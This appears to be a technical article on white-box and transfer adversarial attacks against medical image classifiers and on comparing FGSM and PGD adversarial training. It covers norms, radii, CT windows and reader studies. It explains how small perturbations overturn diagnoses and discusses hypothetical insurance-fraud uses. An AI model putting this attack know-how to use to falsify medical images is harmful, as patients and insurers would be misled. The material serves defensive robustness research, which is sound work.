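# Single-step and iterative adversarial training for medical image classifiers, and how to compare them

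## White-box attacks on medical image classifiers and training against them

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberate tampering. During training, the developer alters each image so that the classifier is likely to get it wrong, then corrects the classifier on the altered image. Medical image classifiers output a diagnosis from retinal photographs, chest X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides. Single-step training makes each altered image with one calculation, while iterative training takes more computation because it repeats the calculation several times per image.

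Published figures seldom show whether single-step or iterative adversarial training holds up better on medical images. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, report that research settings and evaluations differ so much between defences that comparison is difficult, and they built their own benchmark for that reason. To understand why two accurately reported figures can differ, the reader needs to know what an attack consists of and what a robustness figure measures.

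### How a small change to an image changes a diagnosis

A digital image is a list of numbers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 values per image. A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights $\theta$. It turns the image $x$ into a score for each possible diagnosis, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It predicts the diagnosis with the highest probability.

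Training uses a measure of error called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

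The same computation can hold the weights fixed and give the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. This gradient has one number $g_i$ for each pixel value, positive where brightening that value would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. To raise the loss, an attacker brightens the pixel values with positive $g_i$ and darkens those with negative $g_i$. This change is the perturbation $\delta$, and the classifier receives $x+\delta$ in place of $x$.

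The perturbation must be small to escape a human reader's notice. Researchers define "small" precisely using a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose size under a chosen norm is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The most common norm in this work is L-infinity, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value.

A change too faint to see can overturn a diagnosis because an image has so many pixel values. To a first approximation, the loss changes by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$ and $g_i$ is the corresponding entry of the loss gradient. When every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, no term is negative and the sum is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Lowering the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.9 to 0.1 requires the loss to rise by 2.2. With a radius of 0.02 and an image of 150,528 values, the gradient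 entries need an average size of only 0.0007 to produce that rise. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the typical total is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of values. As Dong and colleagues recount, Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised the fast gradient sign method, attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to this near-linear behaviour in many dimensions. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, so attacks that take several steps can do better than a single step.

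All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the percentage it gets right after a stated attack has altered them within a stated norm ball. Some papers give an attack success rate instead. If that rate covers only images that the classifier got right before the attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. For example, a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 7% give a robust accuracy of 83.7%, not 93%. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that papers differ on whether the classifier must have got the original image right for an attack to count.

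### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation in the ball that maximizes the loss $L$ for one image $x$ with correct diagnosis $y$, with the weights held fixed. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss over the images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each small batch, the developer finds a high-loss perturbation for each image, then adjusts the weights on the altered batch.

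Single-step and iterative training share the same objective and differ only in how they approximate its inner maximization. Single-step training takes one step along the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Iterative training takes several smaller steps and projects back into the perturbation ball after each one, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

If the loss stays small for every perturbation in the ball, no attack confined to that ball can succeed. This guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss, which the training procedure can only approximate. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks as the perturbation varies, so a gradient search finds a high point without proving that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several ordinary (non-medical) images and found peaks of very similar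 height. They took this as evidence that the search is good enough in practice, though they admit that isolated higher peaks may exist. The main technical question about single-step training is how far one step falls short of the peak.

Adversarial training can work in medical imaging. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports attacks on a network that finds faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. Adversarial training cut the success rate of optimisation-based white-box attacks to 7% for classification, without a loss in ordinary performance. However, a phantom is much simpler than real patients, and the 7% is an attack success rate, so the conversion difficulty just described applies.

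### The first medical demonstrations

The concern in medicine dates from 2018, when Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers on public data for *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. Each was modelled on a well-known result of the time. One classified retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, one chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and one dermoscopic photographs of the skin for melanoma. All three used ResNet-50, a standard network, trained first on everyday photographs from ImageNet and then on the medical images.

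Without adversarial training, the three classifiers had a clean accuracy of 91.0% on the retinal images, 94.9% on the X-rays and 87.6% on the skin images. A white-box PGD attack with 20 steps and an L-infinity radius of 0.02 reduced accuracy to 0% on all three sets of images. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong predictions on the attacked images was 100%.

Ma and colleagues credit both Finlayson and his co-authors and a paper from the same year by Paschali and colleagues. Ma and colleagues then tested how small the perturbation could be, using the same three tasks and network as Finlayson and his co-authors and radii from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, PGD cut accuracy from 91.03% to 0% on retinal images, from 93.99% to 0% on X-rays and from 87.62% to 0.43% on skin images. They had scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so 1/255 is half the gap between two neighbouring grey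 levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. The radius in the 2018 experiments was numerically about five times as large, before accounting for any difference in pixel scaling.

On the skin images, the single-step FGSM attack left the undefended classifier with 29.98% accuracy, while PGD at the same radius left it with 0.43%. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have overstated the model's robustness by about thirty points. On the other two datasets the gap was under two points, so a reader comparing methods could not correct FGSM results by subtracting a constant.

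Ma and colleagues concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, which they say often need a radius above 8/255. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 8/255 refers to targeted attacks, which must force one particular wrong answer, sometimes out of a thousand. Their own attacks counted any wrong answer as a success, and with two diagnoses there is only one wrong answer. They attribute the fragility to rich biological textures that draw the network's attention away from the lesion and, more importantly in their view, to networks far too large for such a simple task.

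They also reported that simple detectors working on the network's internal features separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 98% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector as well, so this is weak evidence that a detector could replace computationally demanding adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who ignore the defence as of very limited use. More recently, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims high detection rates on radiological images and says that no attacker could adapt to its method. Outside researchers need to test the second claim by trying to break the method.

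### Who would attack, and with what access

Money is the motive discussed most often. Finlayson and colleagues describe a dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure and an insurer that requires a classifier's confirmation before it pays. The dermatologist perturbs borderline images until the classifier confirms every one. In another scenario, a drug company perturbs chest scans so that tumours seem to respond to treatment. An insurer might also perturb mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery. Finlayson and colleagues explain why an attacker would perturb an image rather than submit another patient's. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check for substitution, whereas a perturbed image still belongs to the right patient.

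These cases were hypothetical. Finlayson (2019), the first author, wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, since he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. He thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, and adversarial attacks were nowhere near the top of his worries about medical machine learning. He also suspected that doctors would hesitate to submit an overtly fraudulent image, such as one from another patient, but that many would be comfortable rotating a genuine one or picking the most favourable of several. A rotation can change many pixel values by far more than the radii in these experiments, which puts the rotated image outside the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm ball does not imply robustness to realistic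 attackers, but they defend studying it because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too.

A separate doubt is whether attackers would have access to the model, since a cheating clinic would rarely have the weights of an insurer's classifier. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) consider attacks without full access, called black-box attacks, to be the most realistic scenario in medical imaging.

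White-box tests are usually defended on the grounds that they bound what weaker attackers can do. An insider could submit any perturbation an outsider could, so a model that no insider can fool is also safe from outsiders within the same perturbation ball. A model that resists outsiders may still be fooled by an insider. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which is to design as if the attacker knows the whole system, because secrets about design leak. The bounding argument is sound for the strongest possible white-box attack, but a test runs only particular attacks. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, for language models, that when an attack fails, there may still be fooling inputs that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. If the white-box attack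 was weak, an outsider may even be able to reduce accuracy further than the test did.

The standard method for an attacker without white-box access is to train a surrogate (their own model for the same task), compute the perturbation on it, and hope that it transfers to the target. When Finlayson and colleagues tried this in 2018, the target's accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin images, but their surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Bortsova and colleagues varied what the two models had in common. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and patches of lymph-node tissue, two network architectures, and a perturbation radius of 0.02 on pixel values from −1 to 1. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.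 The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks; "pre-trained" means first trained on ImageNet.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target not pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, neither pre-trained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
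| Different architecture, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, neither pre-trained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Same architecture, neither pre-trained, surrogate trained on separate data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, neither pre-trained, surrogate trained on separate data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On retinal images, when both models started from ImageNet pre-training, an attacker without access to the target model could do as much damage as one with white-box access. Without pre-training, and with a surrogate model that differed from the target in architecture and training images, the same attack lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.66. On lymph-node patches, pre-training made the attack weaker when the architectures matched, and it did not improve clean performance. As a control, the perturbations were shuffled randomly across the image, which keeps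 their strength but destroys their pattern. This lowered the retinal AUC only from 0.86 to 0.85, roughly as expected if the effects of randomly placed changes cancel when summed.

They suggest that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without inside access, since perturbations in their trials became visible before they became highly effective. But those trials used models without pre-training, while pre-training on ImageNet is common in the field. Their own retinal result for pre-trained models, at a radius they judged visually subtle, is evidence against this suggestion. They also advise developers to keep architecture and training data private, as a supplement to explicit defences. Developers can do this, but by Kerckhoffs' principle they should not count it as robustness.

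In every one of Ma's white-box comparisons, PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM. But when the attacks were transferred from a surrogate at a radius of 0.02, FGSM lowered the retinal AUC to 0.44 and PGD lowered it only to 0.56. A robustness figure from a surrogate attack thus depends on how closely the surrogate resembled the target, as well as on the attack and the radius, so a study that doesn't describe this resemblance reports its result incompletely. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no earlier medical study that had explicitly stated a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

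## Choosing the norm and the radius

In a threat model, the norm and the radius limit how much an attacker may change an image. Papers often report them as one number, such as 8/255, but the same number can allow very different changes depending on the norm, the number of pixel values in the image and the scale of those values.

### The two balls and the best step in each

In an image with only two pixel values, an L-infinity radius of 0.02 lets the attacker change each value independently by up to 0.02. On a graph with one change on each axis, the allowed perturbations fill a square with sides of 0.04. Under the L2 norm with the same radius, they fill a disc that touches the square only at the middle of each side, so an attacker who changes one value by the full 0.02 cannot change the other. The corner of the square at (0.02, 0.02) has an L2 length of about 0.028 and lies outside the disc.

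Suppose the loss gradient at this image is $g=(4,-3)$ and the loss is linear, so a perturbation changes the loss by $4\delta_1-3\delta_2$. The L-infinity attacker raises the first value by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, which adds 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 to the loss. The L2 attacker's best step is in the direction of the gradient. The gradient has length 5, so this step is 0.02 × (4/5, −3/5) = (0.016, −0.012), which adds 0.10 to the loss, less than the L-infinity attacker's 0.14.

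For any number of pixel values, the best steps and their gains are

$$\delta_\infty=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad g\cdot\delta_\infty=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

$$\delta_2=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g\cdot\delta_2=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The first line holds because no term $g_i\delta_i$ can exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta\le\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, in which the two sides are equal only when $\delta$ points along $g$.

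The L-infinity step is the FGSM perturbation, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note is the true worst case when the gradient is constant throughout the ball. For a general $L_p$ norm, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that the strongest attack of radius $\varepsilon$ raises a linearised loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $1/p+1/q=1$. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the step that achieves this increase, which changes pixel value $i$ by $\varepsilon\,(|g_i|/\|g\|_q)^{q-1}$ in the direction of $g_i$'s sign. At $p=2$ this is the L2 step, and as $p$ grows it approaches the FGSM step.

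The L-infinity sign step discards the size of each gradient entry, so it changes a background pixel that barely matters as much as the most influential pixel, leaving a faint pattern over the whole image. The L2 step changes pixels most where the gradient is largest. Dong and colleagues made L-infinity the main threat model of their medical survey.

### Why no fixed conversion between the norms exists

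An L-infinity radius limits each pixel value but leaves the total change free to grow with the size of the image. If all $d$ pixel values change by $\varepsilon$, the L2 length of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a radius of 8/255 this gives:

| Image | Pixel values, $d$ | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224, grey | 50,176 | 7.03 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.17 |

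Many perturbations in the ball are shorter than the maximum. Random changes drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 have a typical length of 7.03 on the large colour image, which is the maximum divided by √3. Clipping pixel values to the valid range, from black to white, also shortens some perturbations. For example, it cancels any darkening of the black surround in a retinal photograph.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ as the L2 radius to match an L-infinity radius of $\varepsilon$. They chose this rule on visual grounds, because it keeps the typical change per pixel, and the average ratio of image to perturbation, the same across norms and image sizes. They tested it on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 everyday photographs. With the radii rescaled this way, training against L2 attacks and training against L-infinity attacks gave almost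 the same results.

A developer might instead want the two radii to do equal damage. Setting the two gains equal gives

$$\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

The ratio is 1 when only one entry of the gradient is nonzero and $\sqrt d$ when all entries have the same size. In the two-pixel example it is 7/5, so an L2 radius of 0.028 matches the L-infinity radius of 0.02. If $k$ entries have the same size and the rest are negligible, the ratio is $\sqrt k$.

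If the gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image is spread evenly over 1% of the pixels, or about 1,505 pixel values, an L2 radius of $\sqrt{1505} \times 8/255 \approx 1.22$ raises the linearised loss as much as an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The $\sqrt d$ rule gives a radius of 12.17, which would let the L2 attacker raise the linearised loss ten times as much as the L-infinity attacker.

Mehouachi and Jabari call the square of this ratio a participation ratio and use it to measure how many pixel values effectively carry the gradient. Divided by $d$, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two best steps. In the 1% example the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees, so the two attackers push the image in almost perpendicular directions. This assumes that the remaining gradient entries are tiny but not exactly zero, because the sign of a zero entry is zero and the L-infinity attacker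 does not change that pixel value. If the entries are instead distributed like independent draws from one normal distribution centered at zero, the ratio is about 0.80$\sqrt d$, the equal-damage radius is 9.7 and the angle is 37 degrees. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain the agreement between their curves by a regularity of this kind.

So the $\sqrt d$ rule may be nearly right for one network and wrong by a factor of ten for another. The ratio varies with the image and the network, and can shift during training. A developer can measure it by computing one gradient per test image, and a paper that reports results in both norms would be easier to read if it gave the average ratio.

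A model known to withstand every L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255 is certain to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 8/255, or 0.031, because that is the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the L-infinity ball. For the large colour image, the same L-infinity ball contains perturbations with L2 norms as large as 12.17.

Published pairs of radii follow no common rule. Mehouachi and Jabari plot L-infinity training at 8/255 beside L2 training at 32/255, both on 32 × 32 colour images. The L-infinity ball allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, about 14 times the 0.125 allowed by the L2 ball. A difference between the two trained models may therefore reflect the size of the perturbations as well as the norm.

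### Pixel scales, CT windows and bit depth

A radius also needs a unit. Image files hold whole numbers, but developers rescale them before training, and they do so in several ways. The same printed radius of 8/255 then allows quite different changes to the original image:

| How the developer scales the pixel values | Change that 8/255 allows |
|---|---|
| 8-bit image scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 8 grey levels of 255 |
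| 8-bit image scaled to run from −1 to 1 | 4 grey levels of 255 |
| 8-bit image scaled to run from 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.225 | 1.8 grey levels of 255 |
| 12-bit image scaled to run from 0 to 1 | about 128 grey levels of 4,095 |
| CT scan, window of 80 Hounsfield units scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 2.5 Hounsfield units |
| CT scan, window of 1,500 Hounsfield units scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 47 Hounsfield units |

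The division by a standard deviation is so routine that it is easy to overlook. Networks that start from ImageNet weights usually expect it, and if code adds the perturbation after the division without rescaling the radius, the attack is less than a quarter of its stated size. To allow a perturbation of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, the developer must divide the radius by the standard deviation, here 0.225, which gives 0.139. If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, each needs its own radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the radii of their test attacks as a percentage of the pixel range and their training radii in standardised units, and they tell readers to multiply the training radii by 0.2 before comparing.

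In CT scans, unlike photographs, the radius that matches a given physical change depends on how developers scale the pixel values. Each CT pixel measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at −1,000. Developers choose a window, a range of units that they stretch over the scale from 0 to 1, and clip everything outside it. A window of 80 units is common for the brain, and one of 1,500 for the lungs. A change of 10 units is therefore about 32/255 in the brain window and 1.7/255 in the lung window.

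How much a given radius can change a CT image depends on the intensity window. The phantom in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* contains cylindrical inserts at two contrast levels, 45 and 55 Hounsfield units. In a 1,500-unit window, a radius of 8/255 would allow a change of 47 units, enough to erase the fainter inserts. In an 80-unit window, the same radius would allow a change of only 2.5 units, about one eighteenth of their contrast. The study gives its FGSM radius per pixel on the normalised image, so converting it to Hounsfield units requires the range used in the normalisation.

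The same example gives an upper limit on any sensible radius. Suppose two scans are identical except that one contains an insert 45 units brighter than its background. An attacker who may change each pixel by 22.5 units can dim the insert in the first scan and brighten the same area in the second until the two images match, so no classifier can be right about both. In a 1,500-unit window, this limit is 3.8/255, less than half of the customary 8/255. The limit is less exact for real scans because they also differ in their noise, but testing at a radius near half the contrast of the smallest relevant lesion still doesn't measure the classifier's quality.

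The L2 limit is far lower than the $\sqrt d$ rule suggests. If the insert covers 200 pixels of a 256 × 256 grey image, the change that takes each scan halfway to the other has an L2 length of 0.21. The $\sqrt d$ rule converts 3.8/255 to an L2 radius of 3.84, eighteen times as large. An L2 attacker with that radius can concentrate the change on the lesion and remove it. For diseases that show up in a few pixels, an L-infinity radius in physical units is therefore easier to justify, and an L2 radius should be based on the size and contrast of the lesions instead of on $\sqrt d$.

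The attacker's power also depends on whether the attack comes before or after windowing. Dense bone lies above the brain window, so clipping sets it to 1, and changing it by 2.5 units in the original scan doesn't change the network's input. An attacker who acts after clipping can lower those pixels to 1 − 8/255, which no 2.5-unit change to the original bone could do. Tests that perturb the network's input directly allow this, so the attacker in them is slightly stronger than the Hounsfield figure implies.

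Perturbation sizes reported without units can't be compared reliably between types of scan. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites perturbations of 0.004, with no unit, that cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. These figures do not establish that MRI classifiers are the most fragile, because 0.004 can be a different amount of change on each type of scan. On a 0-to-1 scale, it is about one 8-bit grey level, which on CT could be 0.3 or 6 Hounsfield units, depending on the window. Ordinary MRI brightness has no standard physical unit, and if a developer scales each scan by its brightest pixel, one stray bright spot changes how large a perturbation the radius allows in the original image.

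Rounding can erase an attack with a very small radius. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, attacked classifiers of cancer tissue at radii from 0.00025 to 0.0015. Even if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the largest of these radii is only 0.38 of an 8-bit grey level, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round every pixel value back to the original. Such results measure how sensitive the network is, but only an attacker who can alter the values inside the software, after their conversion to decimals, could exploit that sensitivity.

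### Resizing and copied channels

Hospitals store many images at a higher resolution than the classifier uses. The CT phantom study reduced its images from 512 × 512 to 256 × 256 pixels, and Bortsova and colleagues rescaled retinal photographs to 512 × 512 and chest X-rays to 256 × 256. If the reduction averages each block of four pixels into one, an attacker who changes all four in the same direction by $\varepsilon$ also changes the average by $\varepsilon$, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. The L2 length of the perturbation halves, because it covers a quarter as many values. An L2 radius should therefore be reported with the image resolution, as should an L-infinity radius, though for a different reason.

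At a fixed L-infinity radius, larger images tend to be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks at each size. The enlarged images hold no new information, and clean accuracy stayed the same. But the L1 norm of the gradient, which sets the gain of an L-infinity attack, grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. They had predicted this for untrained networks. The usual random starting weights make each of the $d$ gradient entries shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, so the sum of their absolute values grows like $\sqrt d$. At that rate, going from 224 to 512 pixels a side would multiply the attacker's first-order gain by about 2.3.

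Strong adversarial training with PGD flattened this growth, and the networks then behaved roughly as if they had shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. On photographs with real detail at 256 pixels a side, however, the same researchers got a better balance of accuracy and robustness by adversarially training on the full images than on shrunken ones. The balance may differ for medical images, and shrinking them for safety may also remove small lesions.

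Networks pre-trained on colour photographs expect three channels, so developers copy each grey X-ray or CT slice into all three. Researchers must therefore also choose whether to perturb the image before or after copying. Perturbing it before copying keeps the three channels identical. If they perturb the three-channel copy instead, the channels can change in different directions, giving a slightly coloured image that no scanner produces.

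Attacking the three channels separately is at least as strong as attacking the single grey channel. Suppose a pixel's three channels have gradient entries of 3, −2 and 1. Changing the grey value changes all three channels together, so the entries add up to 2 and the gain is $2\varepsilon$. Attacking the channels separately gives $6\varepsilon$. Under L2, copying the grey image into three channels multiplies the length of a perturbation by √3, so 7.03 on the grey image becomes 12.17 on the copy. To attack the image that the hospital holds, the developer should perturb the single channel and put the copying step inside the model, so that the gradient computation adds the three entries automatically.

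### What human readers notice

Researchers usually defend a radius by calling the perturbation invisible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that finding a norm that matches human perception is a separate research problem, and few medical studies have tested whether doctors can see the perturbations. The CT phantom study usefully defines an attack as imperceptible if a human observer would still give the same confidence score and location, but the researchers themselves judged that their perturbations met this definition.

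Bortsova and colleagues tested how visible FGSM and PGD perturbations were at six radii from 0.01 to 0.06, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The first authors compared a sample of attacked images with the originals side by side. At 0.02, about 2.6 grey levels of 255, the perturbation was already faintly visible on chest X-rays and almost invisible on retinal photographs and lymph-node tissue. A radius that suits one type of image may therefore be too large for another. The first authors knew which images had been attacked and were not a panel of radiologists, so their judgements are a rough guide. The structural similarity index, computed for all the images, also differed between the three types.

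On that index, FGSM perturbations were more noticeable than PGD perturbations of the same radius, so two attacks with equal radii can differ in visibility. Bortsova and colleagues attribute the difference to PGD optimizing the size of the perturbation as well as its effect, but the PGD formula they give has no term that rewards a small size. A more likely reason is that FGSM changes every pixel value by the full radius, while PGD's repeated steps can change direction and leave many values changed by less than that. Their control experiment fits this explanation. When they shuffled the perturbation at random across the retinal image at a radius of 0.06, FGSM noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, while PGD noise lowered it only to 0.84.

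In a blinded test, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked three image tiles of kidney tumour tissue at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and a medical doctor marked whether each result showed noise. The estimated threshold for noticing noise was 0.19 for attacks on a convolutional network and 0.13 for attacks on a vision transformer. If their scale ran from 0 to 1, then 0.19 is 48 grey levels. That is hard to reconcile with Bortsova and colleagues, who began to notice perturbations on tissue images somewhere between 2.6 and 7.7 grey levels. Part of the gap may arise because comparing two images side by side is easier than judging one alone. The actual change may also have been much smaller than the stated radius, since a PGD attack with few or small steps may never reach the edge of a large ball. A threshold of 0.19 from one observer and three tiles should not be used to justify large radii in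 pathology.

Larger reader studies exist for a different kind of tampering, in which a generative network adds or removes signs of disease. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), five breast imaging specialists tried to pick out altered mammograms and found between 29% and 71% of them. In an earlier session with only real images, two of the five recognised about 90% as real and the other three considerably fewer. Showing the specialists 100 pairs of real and altered images did not reliably help, and two readers became significantly worse at recognising real ones. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists read chest CT scans with added or removed lung nodules, and the only oddity any of them reported was some noise near one removal.

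These alterations change the visible content of the image, so the detection rates cannot be used to set a radius for faint noise. They do show that an expert can miss a change that is large at individual pixels. Zhou and colleagues argue that noise attacks may be easier to catch, because the doctor sees an unchanged lesion and a diagnosis that does not match it. This protects patients only where a doctor looks at the image, and in the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, the image might only be checked automatically.

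A developer can run a small reader test on their own images, using a design from an earlier study. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which each participant sees 50 images: ten bird photographs, each shown unaltered and at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first see an example at 8/255 to learn what to look for. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) used a task closer to clinical work. A pathologist assessed 20 tissue images and their attacked copies without knowing the original labels, which tests whether the perturbation changes the diagnosis even if nobody mentions the noise. For generated alterations, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) had radiologists read one set knowing only that a computer had modified some images, and a second set after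 learning what artefacts to expect.

The test should use the display software the readers use at work, because radiologists change the CT window while they read. A perturbation of 47 Hounsfield units takes up 3% of the brightness range in a 1,500-unit window but 59% in an 80-unit window.

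## Single-step training with the fast gradient sign method

Single-step training relies on the loss being nearly linear within the norm ball, so that one signed step comes close to the worst perturbation. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. However, training can itself make the loss sharply curved, sometimes within a fifth of an epoch (one pass through the training images). The model then loses nearly all its robustness, even though it still appears to resist the attack used in training.

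### The procedure and its cost

For each batch of images $x$ with correct diagnoses $y$, the developer does four things:

1. Draw a starting perturbation $\delta_0$, choosing each entry uniformly at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The original method starts from zero instead.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at $x+\delta_0$, and move every entry by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
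3. Clip the result, which means setting any entry outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ to the nearer limit. Clip the altered image to the range from black to white as well.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The first three lines amount to

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\big)$$

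With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a perturbation entry that starts at −6/255 and has a positive gradient moves to 4/255. One that starts at 3/255 would move to 13/255, so clipping sets it to 8/255. About five entries in eight end at the limit, and the rest end inside it.

Each batch in single-step training needs two backward passes (the computations that produce gradients), one for the image and one for the weights. Ordinary training needs one, and iterative training with seven steps needs eight. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 25.4 seconds per epoch for single-step training and 104.9 for seven-step PGD, close to the expected factor of four.

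A variant called "free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the model weights and the input perturbation in one backward pass, and trains on each batch several times in a row. It took 13.1 seconds per epoch in the same tests, but needed 80 epochs to reach a robust accuracy that single-step training reached in 15.

### Abandoned in 2016, revived in 2020

Wong and colleagues recount the early history. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014 and trained networks on the images it produced. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones, and this iterative attack fooled networks trained on single-step images. Mądry and colleagues then trained networks on images from the iterative attack, and most researchers came to regard single-step training as useless.

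"Free" training also takes full-size single steps, but its networks resisted iterative attacks. Wong and colleagues noticed that "free" training starts each perturbation from the previous one, and guessed that any nonzero starting point would work. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with an 18-layer network and three random seeds per setting. They evaluated the networks against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

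| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Start from previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
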